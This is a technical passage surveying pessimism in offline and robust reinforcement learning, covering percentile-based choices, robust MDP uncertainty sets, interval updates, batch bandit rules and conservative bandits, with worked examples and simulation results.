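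Some algorithms raise the percentile over time. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) analyses Bayes-UCB, an online algorithm that picks the action with the highest upper percentile of its posterior. The probability above that percentile falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. For a normal posterior, z rises from 3.1 at step one thousand to 4.8 at step one million. This is the same slow logarithmic growth that the count-based penalties needed to account for repeated checking. An LCB agent that uses a fixed 5th percentile is not protected against repeated checking in this way.

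### Acting on the average or on a low percentile

An agent with a posterior could pick the action with the highest posterior mean, so it isn't obvious that it should subtract a penalty.

Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the action with the highest posterior mean to remedy the optimizer's curse. The posterior mean already accounts for everything in the data, including which estimate came out highest. So if the prior is right, the chosen action is worth its posterior mean on average, and a penalty has no systematic disappointment to correct. Uncertainty still matters, because the less data an action has, the more its estimate is pulled towards the prior mean.

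In the earlier two-action example, suppose A has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and B in 3 of 4. With a flat prior, the posterior means are 0.598 for A and 0.667 for B, so an agent that picks the action with the higher mean picks B. With a Beta(5, 5) prior, equivalent to ten trials with five successes, the means are 0.591 and 0.571, so it picks A. An agent that compares the 5th percentiles of the posteriors picks A even with the flat prior, because they are 0.517 for A and 0.343 for B.

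The prior's correction also eventually shrinks faster than the penalty from a fixed percentile. After n trials, a prior worth k trials moves the observed average a fraction k/(k + n) of the way to the prior mean, and this fraction eventually falls as 1/n. The percentile penalty falls only as 1/√n. So the two kinds of agent may behave alike when data are scarce, but the percentile agent's penalty lasts much longer.

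The obvious difficulty is where the prior should come from. A reader raised it in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's result, and another comment there contains a good test case. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60.

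Here the agent can estimate the prior from the labels, an approach known as hierarchical Bayes. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71, while the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. Nearly all the spread is therefore noise, so the estimate for the box labelled 60 shrinks to about 49 and the agent correctly takes the box with 50. Nine labels give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the method won't always work this well. It also needs many comparable options, which an agent facing one unfamiliar treatment doesn't have.

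Averaging has a further advantage if the agent can keep learning after deployment. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents on data from only one arm of a two-armed bandit, which pays off half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty stayed with that arm for all 100 pulls at test time. The Bayesian agent tried the unseen arm briefly before settling on one. It did much better than the penalised agent when the unseen arm was the better one, and slightly worse otherwise. If the unseen arm's rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that knew this rate would earn 62.5 on average over the 100 pulls, against 50 for always choosing the known arm. This difference is much larger than the expected loss from a few exploratory pulls.

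The case for a low percentile is that an agent acts in only one environment, and good results in other possible environments don't compensate for a disaster in that one. Suppose a new treatment is worth 0.6 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, while the standard treatment is certainly worth 0.5. The new treatment has the higher average, 0.54, but its 5th percentile is 0. A hospital might reasonably refuse to take a one-in-ten risk of adopting a useless treatment for an average gain of 0.04.

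*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to high-stakes problems in which the agent has little data and cannot safely explore. It looks for the policy whose value has the highest α-percentile under the posterior. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this criterion to Delage and Mannor. Finding that policy exactly is intractable in general, so most methods instead plan for the worst case within a set of plausible environments.

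Petrik and colleagues make the strongest case against choosing actions by their lower confidence bounds (LCBs). They measure regret, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one, and seek an action that keeps it small with high posterior probability. An uncertain action may be much better than the safe one, so avoiding it can increase regret. In their example, the safe action is worth exactly 0, and the others have posterior means β standard deviations above 0, where β is the LCB multiplier. Every lower bound is then 0, and the algorithm may pick the safe action on a tie-break. One published algorithm would set β at 7.6 for five such actions and a 10 per cent failure probability. It could therefore pass over an action that has less than a one in a trillion chance of being worse than the safe one.

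A multiplier of 7.6 is extreme, but in their simulations Petrik and colleagues found no multiplier that beat picking the highest posterior mean. However, they computed regret by sampling from the same posterior that the algorithms used, so the prior was correct by construction. They also accept that maximising a lower bound is right if the aim is to make a low percentile of reward as high as possible.

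Averaging makes more sense if the agent can recover from a bad choice and the designer has good grounds for the prior, while the percentile is better suited to a single decision with a harmful worst case. However, the percentile offers little protection against a bad prior. The favourable prior above produced a lower bound of 0.65 for an action that succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

### Using posterior samples to set the penalty

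If the designer does want a lower bound, the remaining problem is how large to make it in a model with many parameters. Jin and colleagues leave a multiplier to be tuned, and offline there is no safe way to tune it by trial and error. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, replace it with a chosen probability. Their method borrows from Thompson sampling, an online algorithm that draws one set of parameters at random from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if they were true. The randomness makes an online agent explore, which is no use offline, so Zhou and colleagues look for the worst plausible draw instead:

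1. Fit a Bayesian model of the reward, and approximate the posterior over its p parameters by a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance Σ̂.
2. Draw a large number of parameter vectors w from it (10,000 in their experiments).
3. Keep those in the credible set, meaning those that satisfy

$$(w-\hat w)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(w-\hat w)\le\chi^2_{1-\alpha}(p)$$

   where the right-hand side is the value that a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − α.
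4. For each state and action, take the lowest reward that any of the remaining draws predicts.
5. In each state, choose the action for which this lowest prediction is highest.

For treatments given in several stages, the method works backwards from the last stage, as pessimistic value iteration does.

Zhou and colleagues use the Bernstein-von Mises theorem to prove that, as the data and the number of draws grow, the bounds lie below the true values for all states and actions at once with probability at least 1 − α. The average loss then has the same kind of upper bound as in pessimistic value iteration, and in a linear model with p features that upper bound falls in proportion to √(p/n). The penalty needs no schedule because it shrinks with the posterior covariance.

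In a linear model with p parameters, the exact worst case over the credible set is the mean prediction minus √χ²₁₋α(p) posterior standard deviations. At α = 0.05 this multiplier is 2.0 for one parameter, 4.3 for ten and 11.2 for a hundred, because the set has to cover all the parameters jointly. For any one action, however, the lowest of 10,000 normal draws is typically about 3.9 standard deviations below the mean, however many parameters the model has. With a hundred parameters, the number of draws therefore limits the pessimism more than α does. Ten times as many draws would increase the distance only to about 4.4 standard deviations, which may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found their results not overly sensitive to the number of draws. But the guarantee for large models relies on far more draws than is practical.

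The simulations used two treatments and between 500 and 3,000 records, with 50 repetitions of each setting. The share of records containing the better treatment ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. When the share was 25 per cent or less, the new method and pessimistic value iteration both outperformed Q-learning without pessimism. At 50 per cent, pessimistic value iteration penalised too heavily and performed worse, while the new method performed about as well as plain Q-learning. The new method performed best in all the two-stage problems, but it used a neural network and was compared with a linear model that probably didn't fit, so these results are weaker evidence about the penalties.

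Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on intensive-care records, where it chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. Its estimated reward was higher than that of plain Q-learning and of conservative Q-learning at its default settings. They estimated the reward by reweighting past records, since no patient received treatment under the learned policies.

### What a credible bound promises

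A 95 per cent credible bound holds 95 per cent of the time on average over environments drawn from the prior, but it is not guaranteed to hold that often in the agent's particular environment. Suppose again that the true success rate is 0.6 and the agent has 100 trials. The lower bound is the posterior's 5th percentile, and it holds if it is at or below 0.6. With the flat prior, it holds in about 96 per cent of possible datasets. With the favourable Beta(80, 20) prior, it holds in only about 4 per cent. Both bounds are still correct in the Bayesian sense. If success rates were drawn from Beta(80, 20), a rate as low as 0.6 would almost never come up, and the second bound would hold in 95 per cent of cases.

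Under the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, this gap normally closes as data accumulate, but it may not close for an agent that gathers its own data. Du and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with two actions and two batches of 10,000 trials each, and checked how often a 95 per cent credible interval contained the true difference between the actions. The intervals had the right coverage when the actions clearly differed. When the actions were nearly equal, coverage was too high for some differences and too low for others, even though the prior had almost no influence left.

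This happens because the results of the first batch determine how the algorithm divides the second. If one action is clearly better, the division is predictable. If the two actions are nearly equal, the division depends on chance however large the batches are, and the estimates no longer have normally distributed errors. The posterior does not depend on how the agent chose its trials, so it is the same as if the same data had come from a fixed plan. The excess and the shortfall in coverage cancel out when averaged over a prior, but an agent in a single environment gets only one of them.

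*The E-Posterior* (2023) proposes replacing the posterior with an e-posterior, whose guarantees hold for every parameter value, whether or not the prior is right. Like the theorems above, it assumes that the model itself is correct.

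## Robust planning: shrinking the set of environments held possible

A robust agent is pessimistic about the environment, whereas the penalties described so far lower the estimated value of an action. For each action in each state, the agent keeps an uncertainty set of transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and it plans as if the worst of them were true. An MDP with such sets is called a robust MDP. The radius of a set is the greatest distance allowed between its members and the agent's best estimate, so a rule for shrinking the radius is a pessimism schedule.

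### The robust Bellman update

Value iteration repeats a step known as the Bellman update. The robust version adds a minimum:

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in P(s,a)} \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \right]$$

Here P(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. The planner finds the worst plausible probabilities for each action, then picks the action whose worst case is best. If every set contains the true probabilities, the resulting value is a lower bound on the policy's expected return. The sets are called rectangular because the planner looks for the worst case separately for each state and action.

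The most common sets use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Suppose an action has led to three states 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and these states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The expected value is 0.75. With an L1 radius of 0.2, the worst case moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value to 0.65. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) proved in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* that the worst case lowers the expected value by at most half the radius times the gap between the highest and lowest next-state values. Robust planning with L1 sets is therefore close to pessimistic value iteration, except that the penalty also depends on how much the next states differ in value, and is zero if they are all worth the same, however large the set is.

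### The radius that the data justify

The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. With S possible next states there are 2^S − 2 such groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for one group, and the union bound extends this to all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities therefore lie within an L1 distance of

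$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}$$

from the observed frequencies, where n is the visit count. The table gives this radius for S = 10 and δ = 0.05. The penalties assume that next-state values range from 0 to 1, and the last column is explained below.

| Visits | L1 radius | Largest penalty | Hoeffding penalty for fixed values | Matching KL radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.099 |
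| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.00099 |

Both penalties fall as 1/√n, but the robust one is 1.8 times as large because the set allows for errors in every group of states at once. The radius grows roughly as √S, so keeping it fixed takes a number of visits to each state-action pair proportional to S. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that the total data required therefore grows roughly as the square of the number of states. Their formula gives a slightly larger radius because it covers every state-action pair at once.

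### The same caution in other units

Some planners measure the size of a set by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two lists of probabilities p and q is the sum of p ln(p/q). For small differences the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so a suitable KL radius falls as 1/n where a distance would fall as 1/√n. For example, a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.020 from a fair coin. If it lands heads 55 per cent of the time, the difference is half as large and the divergence is about a quarter as large, at 0.005.

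*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) links the two measures through Pinsker's inequality, which implies that every member of a set with KL radius κ lies within an L1 distance of √(2κ) from the set's centre. A KL radius of 9.9/n therefore matches the L1 radius in the table. It is also about the right size, since the usual large-sample approximation gives 8.5/n for ten next states at 95 per cent confidence.

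Using the 1/n rate for an L1 set would make the agent overconfident. At 1,000 visits, an L1 radius of 9.9/n is 0.0099, while the typical L1 error for ten equally likely next states is about 0.076.

An important difference between the two kinds of set is whether they allow for outcomes that the data don't contain. In Ramani's definition, a distribution that gives any probability to such an outcome has an infinite KL divergence from the observed frequencies. A KL set centred on those frequencies therefore rules out a disaster until it has happened once, whereas an L1 set allows for it.

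A third measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It suits continuous quantities such as wind speed, where an outcome close to an observed one shouldn't count as entirely new. Ramani gives radii large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. For N observations of a quantity with m dimensions, the radius eventually falls as N^(−1/2) if m is 1 and as N^(−1/m) if m is 3 or more. It falls more slowly in higher dimensions because N points spread over an m-dimensional region lie about N^(−1/m) apart, and probability between the points has to move about that far to reach one. Going from 100 to 10,000 observations cuts the radius by a factor of 10 in one dimension but only 1.6 in ten dimensions.

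This slow rate applies if the set has to contain the true distribution, but a lower bound on value doesn't require that. For a single value function fixed in advance, the error of an average over N observations falls as 1/√N in any number of dimensions. The worst case within a Wasserstein radius ε lowers the expected value by roughly ε times the function's steepest slope, so a radius that falls as 1/√N can cover the error. But the planner computes its value function from the same data, so the function isn't fixed in advance.

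### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

Petrik and Russell worked out how to exploit this gap. For a valid lower bound, the worst case in each set has to be at least as bad as the truth only for the value function the planner ends up with. A set built to contain the true probabilities meets this condition for every possible value function. In the table above, that extra protection made the penalty 1.8 times as large, and with 100 next states the factor would be 4.9.

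Their algorithm, RSVF, uses samples from a Bayesian posterior to build sets around the value functions that matter:

1. Start with a rough value function.
2. For each state and action, find a low posterior percentile of the expected next-state value, under each value function collected so far.
3. Build the smallest L1 set whose worst case is at or below that percentile for every one of those functions. The set need not be centred on the best estimate.
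4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
5. Stop if the sets are also safe for the resulting value function. Otherwise add that function to the collection and go back to step 2.

The loop may never stop, in which case the algorithm can use ordinary Bayesian credible sets instead. These are the smallest L1 sets around the posterior mean that contain a chosen share of the posterior probability. Like the credible bounds in the previous section, both constructions depend on the prior.

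Petrik and Russell first tested a single transition to one of five states, with values from 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets of each size. At 95 per cent confidence, a bound with no excess caution should fail 5 per cent of the time. The bounds from Hoeffding sets and credible sets never failed, while those from RSVF failed 5 per cent of the time, as intended, and were tighter. They then used RiverSwim, a small MDP in which the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. With an uninformative prior, the credible sets were only slightly less cautious than the Hoeffding sets, and RSVF was much less cautious than both. No robust method's bound failed in any of the 100 repetitions, so even RSVF was too cautious.

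The shape of a set matters as well as its size. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three outcomes, whose rewards are 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and whose average posterior probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. Uncertainty about which of the two good outcomes will occur doesn't affect the expected return, but a standard L1 set allows for it just as much as for uncertainty about the bad one. At 80 per cent confidence, the standard set guarantees a return of only −0.06. A set with about the same volume, but narrower in the direction of the bad outcome, guarantees 0.16. The 20th percentile of the posterior return is about 0.15, so the reshaped set leaves almost no excess caution.

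Across five test problems, reshaping the sets cut the guaranteed loss by an average factor of 2.8 with Bayesian sets and 1.6 with sets based on Hoeffding's inequality. The loss with Bayesian sets fell from 0.77 to 0.12 of the return expected under the average model in a pole-balancing task, but only from 0.97 to 0.90 in an inventory problem. For the Hoeffding-based sets, the guarantee holds only if the designer chooses the shape using separate data.

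Russel and colleagues report guaranteed returns for RiverSwim at 95 per cent confidence. The guaranteed return was 490 with the standard Hoeffding L1 set, 655 with its reshaped version, 2,278 with the credible set, and 21,591 with the reshaped credible set. All four sets use the same number of observations, so the choice of set can matter far more than a modest change in how fast its radius shrinks.

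### Why rectangular sets remain too cautious

RSVF had the intended failure rate for a single transition but never failed in a full MDP. Rectangularity probably accounts for much of the difference, because it lets every state and action take its worst case at the same time.

Suppose a plan passes through ten states, and the agent's errors about them are independent and normal with the same standard deviation. A 95 per cent lower bound at each step subtracts 1.645 standard deviations, or 16.45 over the ten steps. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is √10 (about 3.16) times that of one step. The total penalty is therefore 5.2 standard deviations of the total error. The chance that the total error exceeds this penalty is about one in ten million, although the designer asked for one in twenty. The union bound adds even more caution, and Behzadian and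 colleagues consider it impractical when there are many states and actions.

Errors that share a cause create a different problem. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) studies a drone that flies between obstacles in unknown wind. A rectangular planner can plan for wind that blows towards the nearest obstacle wherever the drone is, though no real wind does so.

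Planners accept this excess because robust planning with arbitrary sets is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A compromise called s-rectangularity links the worst cases of different actions in the same state but still treats states separately. The best policy may then have to choose randomly between actions. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derived larger bounds on the data required in this case, partly because the bounds must also cover random policies.

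### Fixed and shrinking radii

Whether the radius should shrink at all depends on why the agent needs it. If the only problem is a limited sample, the radius should fall towards zero as the sample grows. If the environment may differ from the one that produced the data, the radius also has to cover that difference, which more data from the old environment won't reduce. Yang and colleagues give the example of a treatment policy that one hospital learns from another hospital's records.

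Their analysis keeps the radius ρ fixed as data accumulate. They proved that the estimated robust value approaches the true robust value at a rate of 1/√n, with errors that become normally distributed, which allows a confidence interval for the robust value. But the robust value at a fixed radius is generally lower than the best achievable value, so the agent stays cautious however much data it has.

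The analysis left open what happens when the radius ρ shrinks. For L1 sets, the upper bound on the data needed is proportional to (2 + ρ)²/ρ². It rises 92-fold when ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and it is infinite at zero. The true requirement can't be infinite there, because at ρ = 0 the problem is ordinary planning, which needs only a finite amount of data. The matching lower bound stays finite as ρ falls, so the gap between the bounds grows without limit as a schedule shrinks the radius toward zero. For KL sets, Yang and colleagues give no explicit lower bound.

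Ramani's result covers the shrinking case for Borel spaces, a broad class that includes continuous states such as positions and speeds. The agent knows how its state responds to an action and a random disturbance, but it doesn't know the disturbance's distribution. It has N independent observations of the disturbance. If the radius goes to zero as N grows and the distance measure is suitable, both the robust value and the actual performance of the robust policy converge to the optimum.

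For a finite sample, the radius has to satisfy two conditions. It must be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with the chosen probability, and small enough to keep the loss below a chosen tolerance ℓ. With Wasserstein sets and m at least 3, Ramani's conditions amount to

$$\left(\frac{C}{N}\right)^{1/m} \le \varepsilon \le \frac{\ell}{2D}$$

where C depends on the failure probability and on the distribution of the disturbance, and D depends on the discount factor and on how sharply costs and states respond to changes. A radius that meets both conditions exists only if N is at least C(2D/ℓ)^m. Halving the tolerated loss therefore means halving the radius and collecting 2^m times as much data, which is 8 times for m = 3 and 1,024 times for m = 10.

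The formula shows how these quantities depend on each other, but it is less useful for choosing a sample size. With costs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, D is at least 10,000. When m is 3, keeping the loss below 1 per cent of the largest possible total cost would take at least 8 trillion × C observations. The result also assumes that the same disturbance acts in every state, so that each observation is informative about all of them. In an MDP where each state and action has its own unknown probabilities, the total number of observations would not justify shrinking every radius.

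Ramani also shows that more data alone doesn't make an ordinary estimate safe to rely on. In one constructed example, an agent plans with the observed frequencies and no uncertainty set. For every odd sample size, the probability that its predicted cost is at least as high as its actual cost is exactly one half.

If the data come from a distribution other than the one the agent will face, Ramani's bound on the loss has two parts. One shrinks with the radius, and the other depends on the distance between the distributions and doesn't shrink with more data. An agent exposed to both kinds of error needs a radius that falls to a minimum above zero. The sample size can't determine that minimum, but some methods estimate a radius from the agent's past forecast errors.

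### Intervals that combine a prior with counts

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that shrinks its sets much faster than the formulas above. Each set is an interval for the probability of one transition. The agent explores with a policy optimal under the most favourable probabilities in the intervals, and it can stop at any time and output a policy optimal under the least favourable ones. Exploring this way avoids the trap in the earlier two-action example, where pessimism kept the agent from ever trying the better action again. The agent must know in advance which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

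Each interval starts from a prior interval with a lower and a higher strength, which act as numbers of earlier observations. Suppose a new batch contains N visits to a state and action, and k of them led to the next state in question. Each end b of the interval then moves to

$$b' = \frac{s\,b + k}{s + N}$$

where s is the higher strength if the data agree with that end and the lower strength if they conflict with it. Data conflict with the lower end if the observed frequency k/N is below it, and with the upper end if k/N is above it. After each batch, both strengths rise by N.

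In a conflict, the end that the data have crossed moves further than it otherwise would, because it uses the lower strength. If the opposite end still uses the higher strength, the interval can widen. (The formulas as Suilen and colleagues print them switch strengths for all next states as soon as one of them conflicts. With only two next states, both ends would then usually switch together, and the interval would move without widening.)

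Suilen and colleagues tested the method with strengths of 5 and 10 and prior intervals from 0.0001 to 0.9999. They compared it with three others:

- PAC (probably approximately correct) intervals, which use Hoeffding's inequality;
- single estimates with no intervals;
- the intervals of UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, which they adapted to output a robust policy.

The six test environments included a chain of 30 states, a slippery grid, a bandit with 99 arms and two versions of a betting game. Over 100 repetitions, the new method was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, though PAC intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both methods chose wrong actions after about 5 trajectories (runs through the environment) and had recovered by about 100. UCRL2 made a similar mistake after about 1,000 trajectories and recovered only after 100,000. Its formula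 helps explain the delay, because with 30 states its intervals rule out almost nothing until a state-action pair has several thousand visits.

They also compared each policy's predicted value with the value it achieved. Predictions from single estimates were often too high, while those from the interval methods were usually conservative. To cover all transitions at once, the PAC method should divide the permitted failure probability among them, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. The printed formula divides the width of the interval instead, which makes the intervals far too narrow. If the code does the same, the PAC intervals in these tests don't have their stated guarantee.

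### How often the updated intervals contain the truth

When the data agree with both ends of the prior interval, the width of the updated interval is the prior width times s/(s + N). Once N is much larger than s, this width falls as 1/N, while the sampling error of the observed frequency falls only as 1/√N. The table shows the widths for a prior width of 1, a strength s of 10, a single batch of data and a true probability of 0.5. The last column gives the width of a 95 per cent Hoeffding interval.

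| Visits | Width | Standard error | Contains the truth | Hoeffding width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.158 | 100% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.016 | 27% | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 9% | 0.027 |

At 1,000 visits the interval contains the true value only about a quarter of the time, because the number of transitions to the next state must be between 495 and 505 and has a standard deviation of 16. This range stays about ten wide at any sample size, but the standard deviation of the count grows as √N.

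This doesn't contradict anything Suilen and colleagues proved. Their result on how often the intervals contain the true probabilities applies only to the PAC intervals. For the updated intervals, they state only that each one converges to the true probability as the data grow without limit, if the environment stays the same. An interval can converge this way while containing the true probability less and less often, because its width and its error both shrink to zero but the width shrinks faster.

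The predictions in the experiments can be conservative despite the low coverage, because rectangularity adds caution that partly makes up for the narrow intervals. A lower bound on value depends only on the unfavourable end of each interval, and at 1,000 visits that end is on the safe side of the truth about 64 per cent of the time. If a plan's value depends equally on ten such transitions with independent errors, the ten small margins add up faster than the errors do, and the bound on the total holds about 84 per cent of the time. This effect weakens as data accumulate, and after 100,000 visits to each transition the bound holds 54 per cent of the time.

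Schnitzer and colleagues use narrow intervals like these, which carry no guarantee, only to learn a policy from one group of sample environments. To check that the policy is safe, they then compute its guaranteed performance from a second group, using intervals with a stated confidence. If the narrow intervals lead to a bad policy, this check should reveal it.

### Adapting when the environment changes

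Suilen and colleagues also tested what happens when the environment changes during learning. For these tests they capped the strengths, so that old data could not outweigh new data indefinitely. (Discounting old observations or dropping them from a sliding window serves the same purpose.)

Suppose a transition occurs in 500 of the first 1,000 visits, then its probability jumps and it occurs in 950 of the next 1,000. With starting strengths of 5 and 10 and no cap, the interval moves from 0.495–0.505 to 0.721–0.727. It is no wider, even though the new data conflict with the old, and it lies far below the new probability of about 0.95. With caps of 50 and 100, the interval moves to 0.909–0.929, which is twice as wide as the original interval and much closer to 0.95, though still too low.

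In the chain environment, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities at points ranging from 100 to 100,000 trajectories, which made the opposite action best. Only the updated intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the change, and they recovered faster with lower caps. The single estimates and UCRL2 had similar caps but did not recover. The researchers left out PAC intervals because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all observations come from the same distribution.

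The agent also had to keep trying actions that looked worse. In the main version of the test, it followed its optimistic policy 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one of the remaining actions at random. This mattered most in the chain environment, because an agent that never tries the other actions gets no data that could conflict with its old intervals.

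## Evidence from bandits: how much pessimism, and for how long

Whether an agent should try actions that look worse depends on how many choices it has left, and bandits are simple enough to work this out. The simplest case is an agent that uses a fixed dataset to make one choice and learns nothing afterwards.

### One choice from a fixed dataset

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put pessimism and optimism on a single scale. Their agent picks the arm with the highest value of

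$$m_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where m_i is the average reward of arm i and n_i is its count. A negative α gives the LCB algorithm and a positive α gives UCB. If α is zero, the agent is "greedy" and simply picks the highest average. Regret here is an average over possible datasets.

In the worst case, the sign of α hardly matters. With k arms and any α between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and +√(2 ln(k/δ)), the regret is at most a constant times √(ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the count of the least-tried arm. No algorithm can guarantee better than a constant times 1/√n_min. All three rules are therefore minimax optimal up to logarithms, meaning that no algorithm has a much better worst case.

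The least-tried arm could be either the best or the worst. A pessimist may pass it over when it is the best, and an optimist may pick it when it is the worst. Either mistake can reduce the expected reward by about as much as the uncertainty about that arm's value. Rashidinejad and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to pessimism because they held the coverage coefficient fixed, which limits how rarely the best arm can appear in the data, whereas Xiao and colleagues allow the best arm to be the least-tried one.

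The rules differ a great deal on particular problems. Number the arms from best to worst, and let Δ_i be the amount by which arm i falls short of the best. Writing ℓ for ln(k/δ) and leaving out a final +δ, the upper bounds on regret are:

| Rule | Regret is at most the smallest value, over all arms i, of |
|---|---|
| LCB | Δ_i + √(8ℓ/n_i) |
| UCB | Δ_i + the largest √(8ℓ/n_j) among arms j worse than i |
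| Greedy | Δ_i + √(2ℓ/n_i) + the largest √(2ℓ/n_j) among arms j worse than i |

LCB does well if the data contain many trials of at least one good arm, and UCB does well if they contain many trials of every bad arm, since it may otherwise pick a bad arm that has few trials. The greedy rule needs both conditions to do well.

LCB's condition is usually easier to meet. Suppose the dataset has many trials of some arms and one trial of each of the others. LCB then does about as well as the best of the well-tried arms, and UCB about as well as the worst of the neglected ones. UCB's bound is lower only if every neglected arm is better than every well-tried arm. If five of ten arms are well tried and chance decides which five, the probability of this is 1 in 252, compared with 1 in 2 when there are only two arms and one is well tried.

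Xiao and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 arms, whose means ran from 1 down to about 0 in steps of 0.01, with normal noise of standard deviation one. LCB did best when 30 per cent of the data came from the best arm and the rest was spread evenly over the others, and also when the tenth-best arm was favoured instead. UCB did best when only 0.01 per cent of the data came from the best arm, and when the data almost left out all ten of the best arms. In these last two cases the arms with the least data happened to be good ones, so optimism about them helped.

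In further simulations, a random half or quarter of the arms had 100 trials each. The share of problems on which LCB beat both other rules quickly approached one as the number of arms grew. This result depends on choosing the well-tried arms at random. A logging policy that favoured good arms would help LCB further, while one that avoided them would help UCB.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

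An instance-optimal rule does nearly as well on each problem as the best reasonable rule for that problem. Online learners can achieve a version of this in the long run, but Xiao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve it with a fixed dataset, even up to a constant factor.

A two-armed example shows why. Arm 1 has 400 trials and arm 2 has 100, the noise has standard deviation one, and the arms' means differ by 0.3. LCB uses α = −1 and UCB uses α = +1. If arm 1 is better, LCB picks the wrong arm 0.09 per cent of the time and UCB 1.3 per cent, about 14 times as often. With four times as much data, both errors become very rare, but UCB makes them about 140 times as often as LCB. If arm 2 is better, the two error rates are reversed. The greedy rule's error rate lies between the other two in both cases, and its ratio to the better rule's rate also grows with more data.

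More data therefore don't determine which rule is better in relative terms, although the absolute losses in this example soon become negligible. The choice of rule matters most when some arms still have little data.

To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide each rule's regret on a problem by the problem's difficulty. They measure difficulty as the error a good estimator would make in estimating the best arm's value, even if the best arm were known. By this criterion, LCB is within a factor of about √(ln n) of optimal on every problem, where n is the size of the dataset. UCB and the greedy rule can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

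This supports pessimism only if the weighting is reasonable. If the best arm has a single trial, its value is hard to estimate, so the criterion penalizes LCB little for missing it. The criterion gives most weight to problems where the data are informative about the best arm, which are the problems where pessimism works. Xiao and colleagues accept this and present the result as a description of when pessimism helps.

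A high lower bound doesn't guarantee low regret. In an example like one in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), arm A is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and arm B between 0.3 and 0.7. LCB picks A, but either arm could be worth up to 0.3 less than the other. An agent that tosses a coin between them has an expected shortfall of at most 0.15. In simulations, Petrik and colleagues found that randomising this way can reduce regret substantially.

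### Paying for exploration from a surplus

If the agent goes on acting, what it learns from a poor choice can make up for the lost reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any time. The current website is the default arm, with a known average reward μ₀, and the alternatives are the other arms. After every round t, the total expected reward must be at least (1 − τ)μ₀t, where τ is the permitted loss, here 0.1.

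Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a budget, which is the surplus above this minimum. In each round it does the following:

1. Find the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Work out what the budget would be after playing that arm, counting every pull of an alternative, past or proposed, at the arm's current lower confidence bound.
3. If the result is at least zero, play the arm. Otherwise play the default.

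Suppose the default gives a reward of 0.5, as in one of their experiments. The minimum is then 0.45 a round, so each default pull adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm has a lower bound of zero, so pulling it uses 0.45 of the budget, which takes nine default pulls to build up.

Suppose the agent has one new arm besides the default, and the new arm's observed average stays at 0.6. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the tighter of Wu and colleagues' two penalties is about 4/√n. The table shows how many default pulls the agent needs to cover its pulls of the new arm.

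| Pulls of new arm | Its lower bound | Shortfall to cover | Default pulls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 44 | 0 | 19.8 | 396 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 500 |
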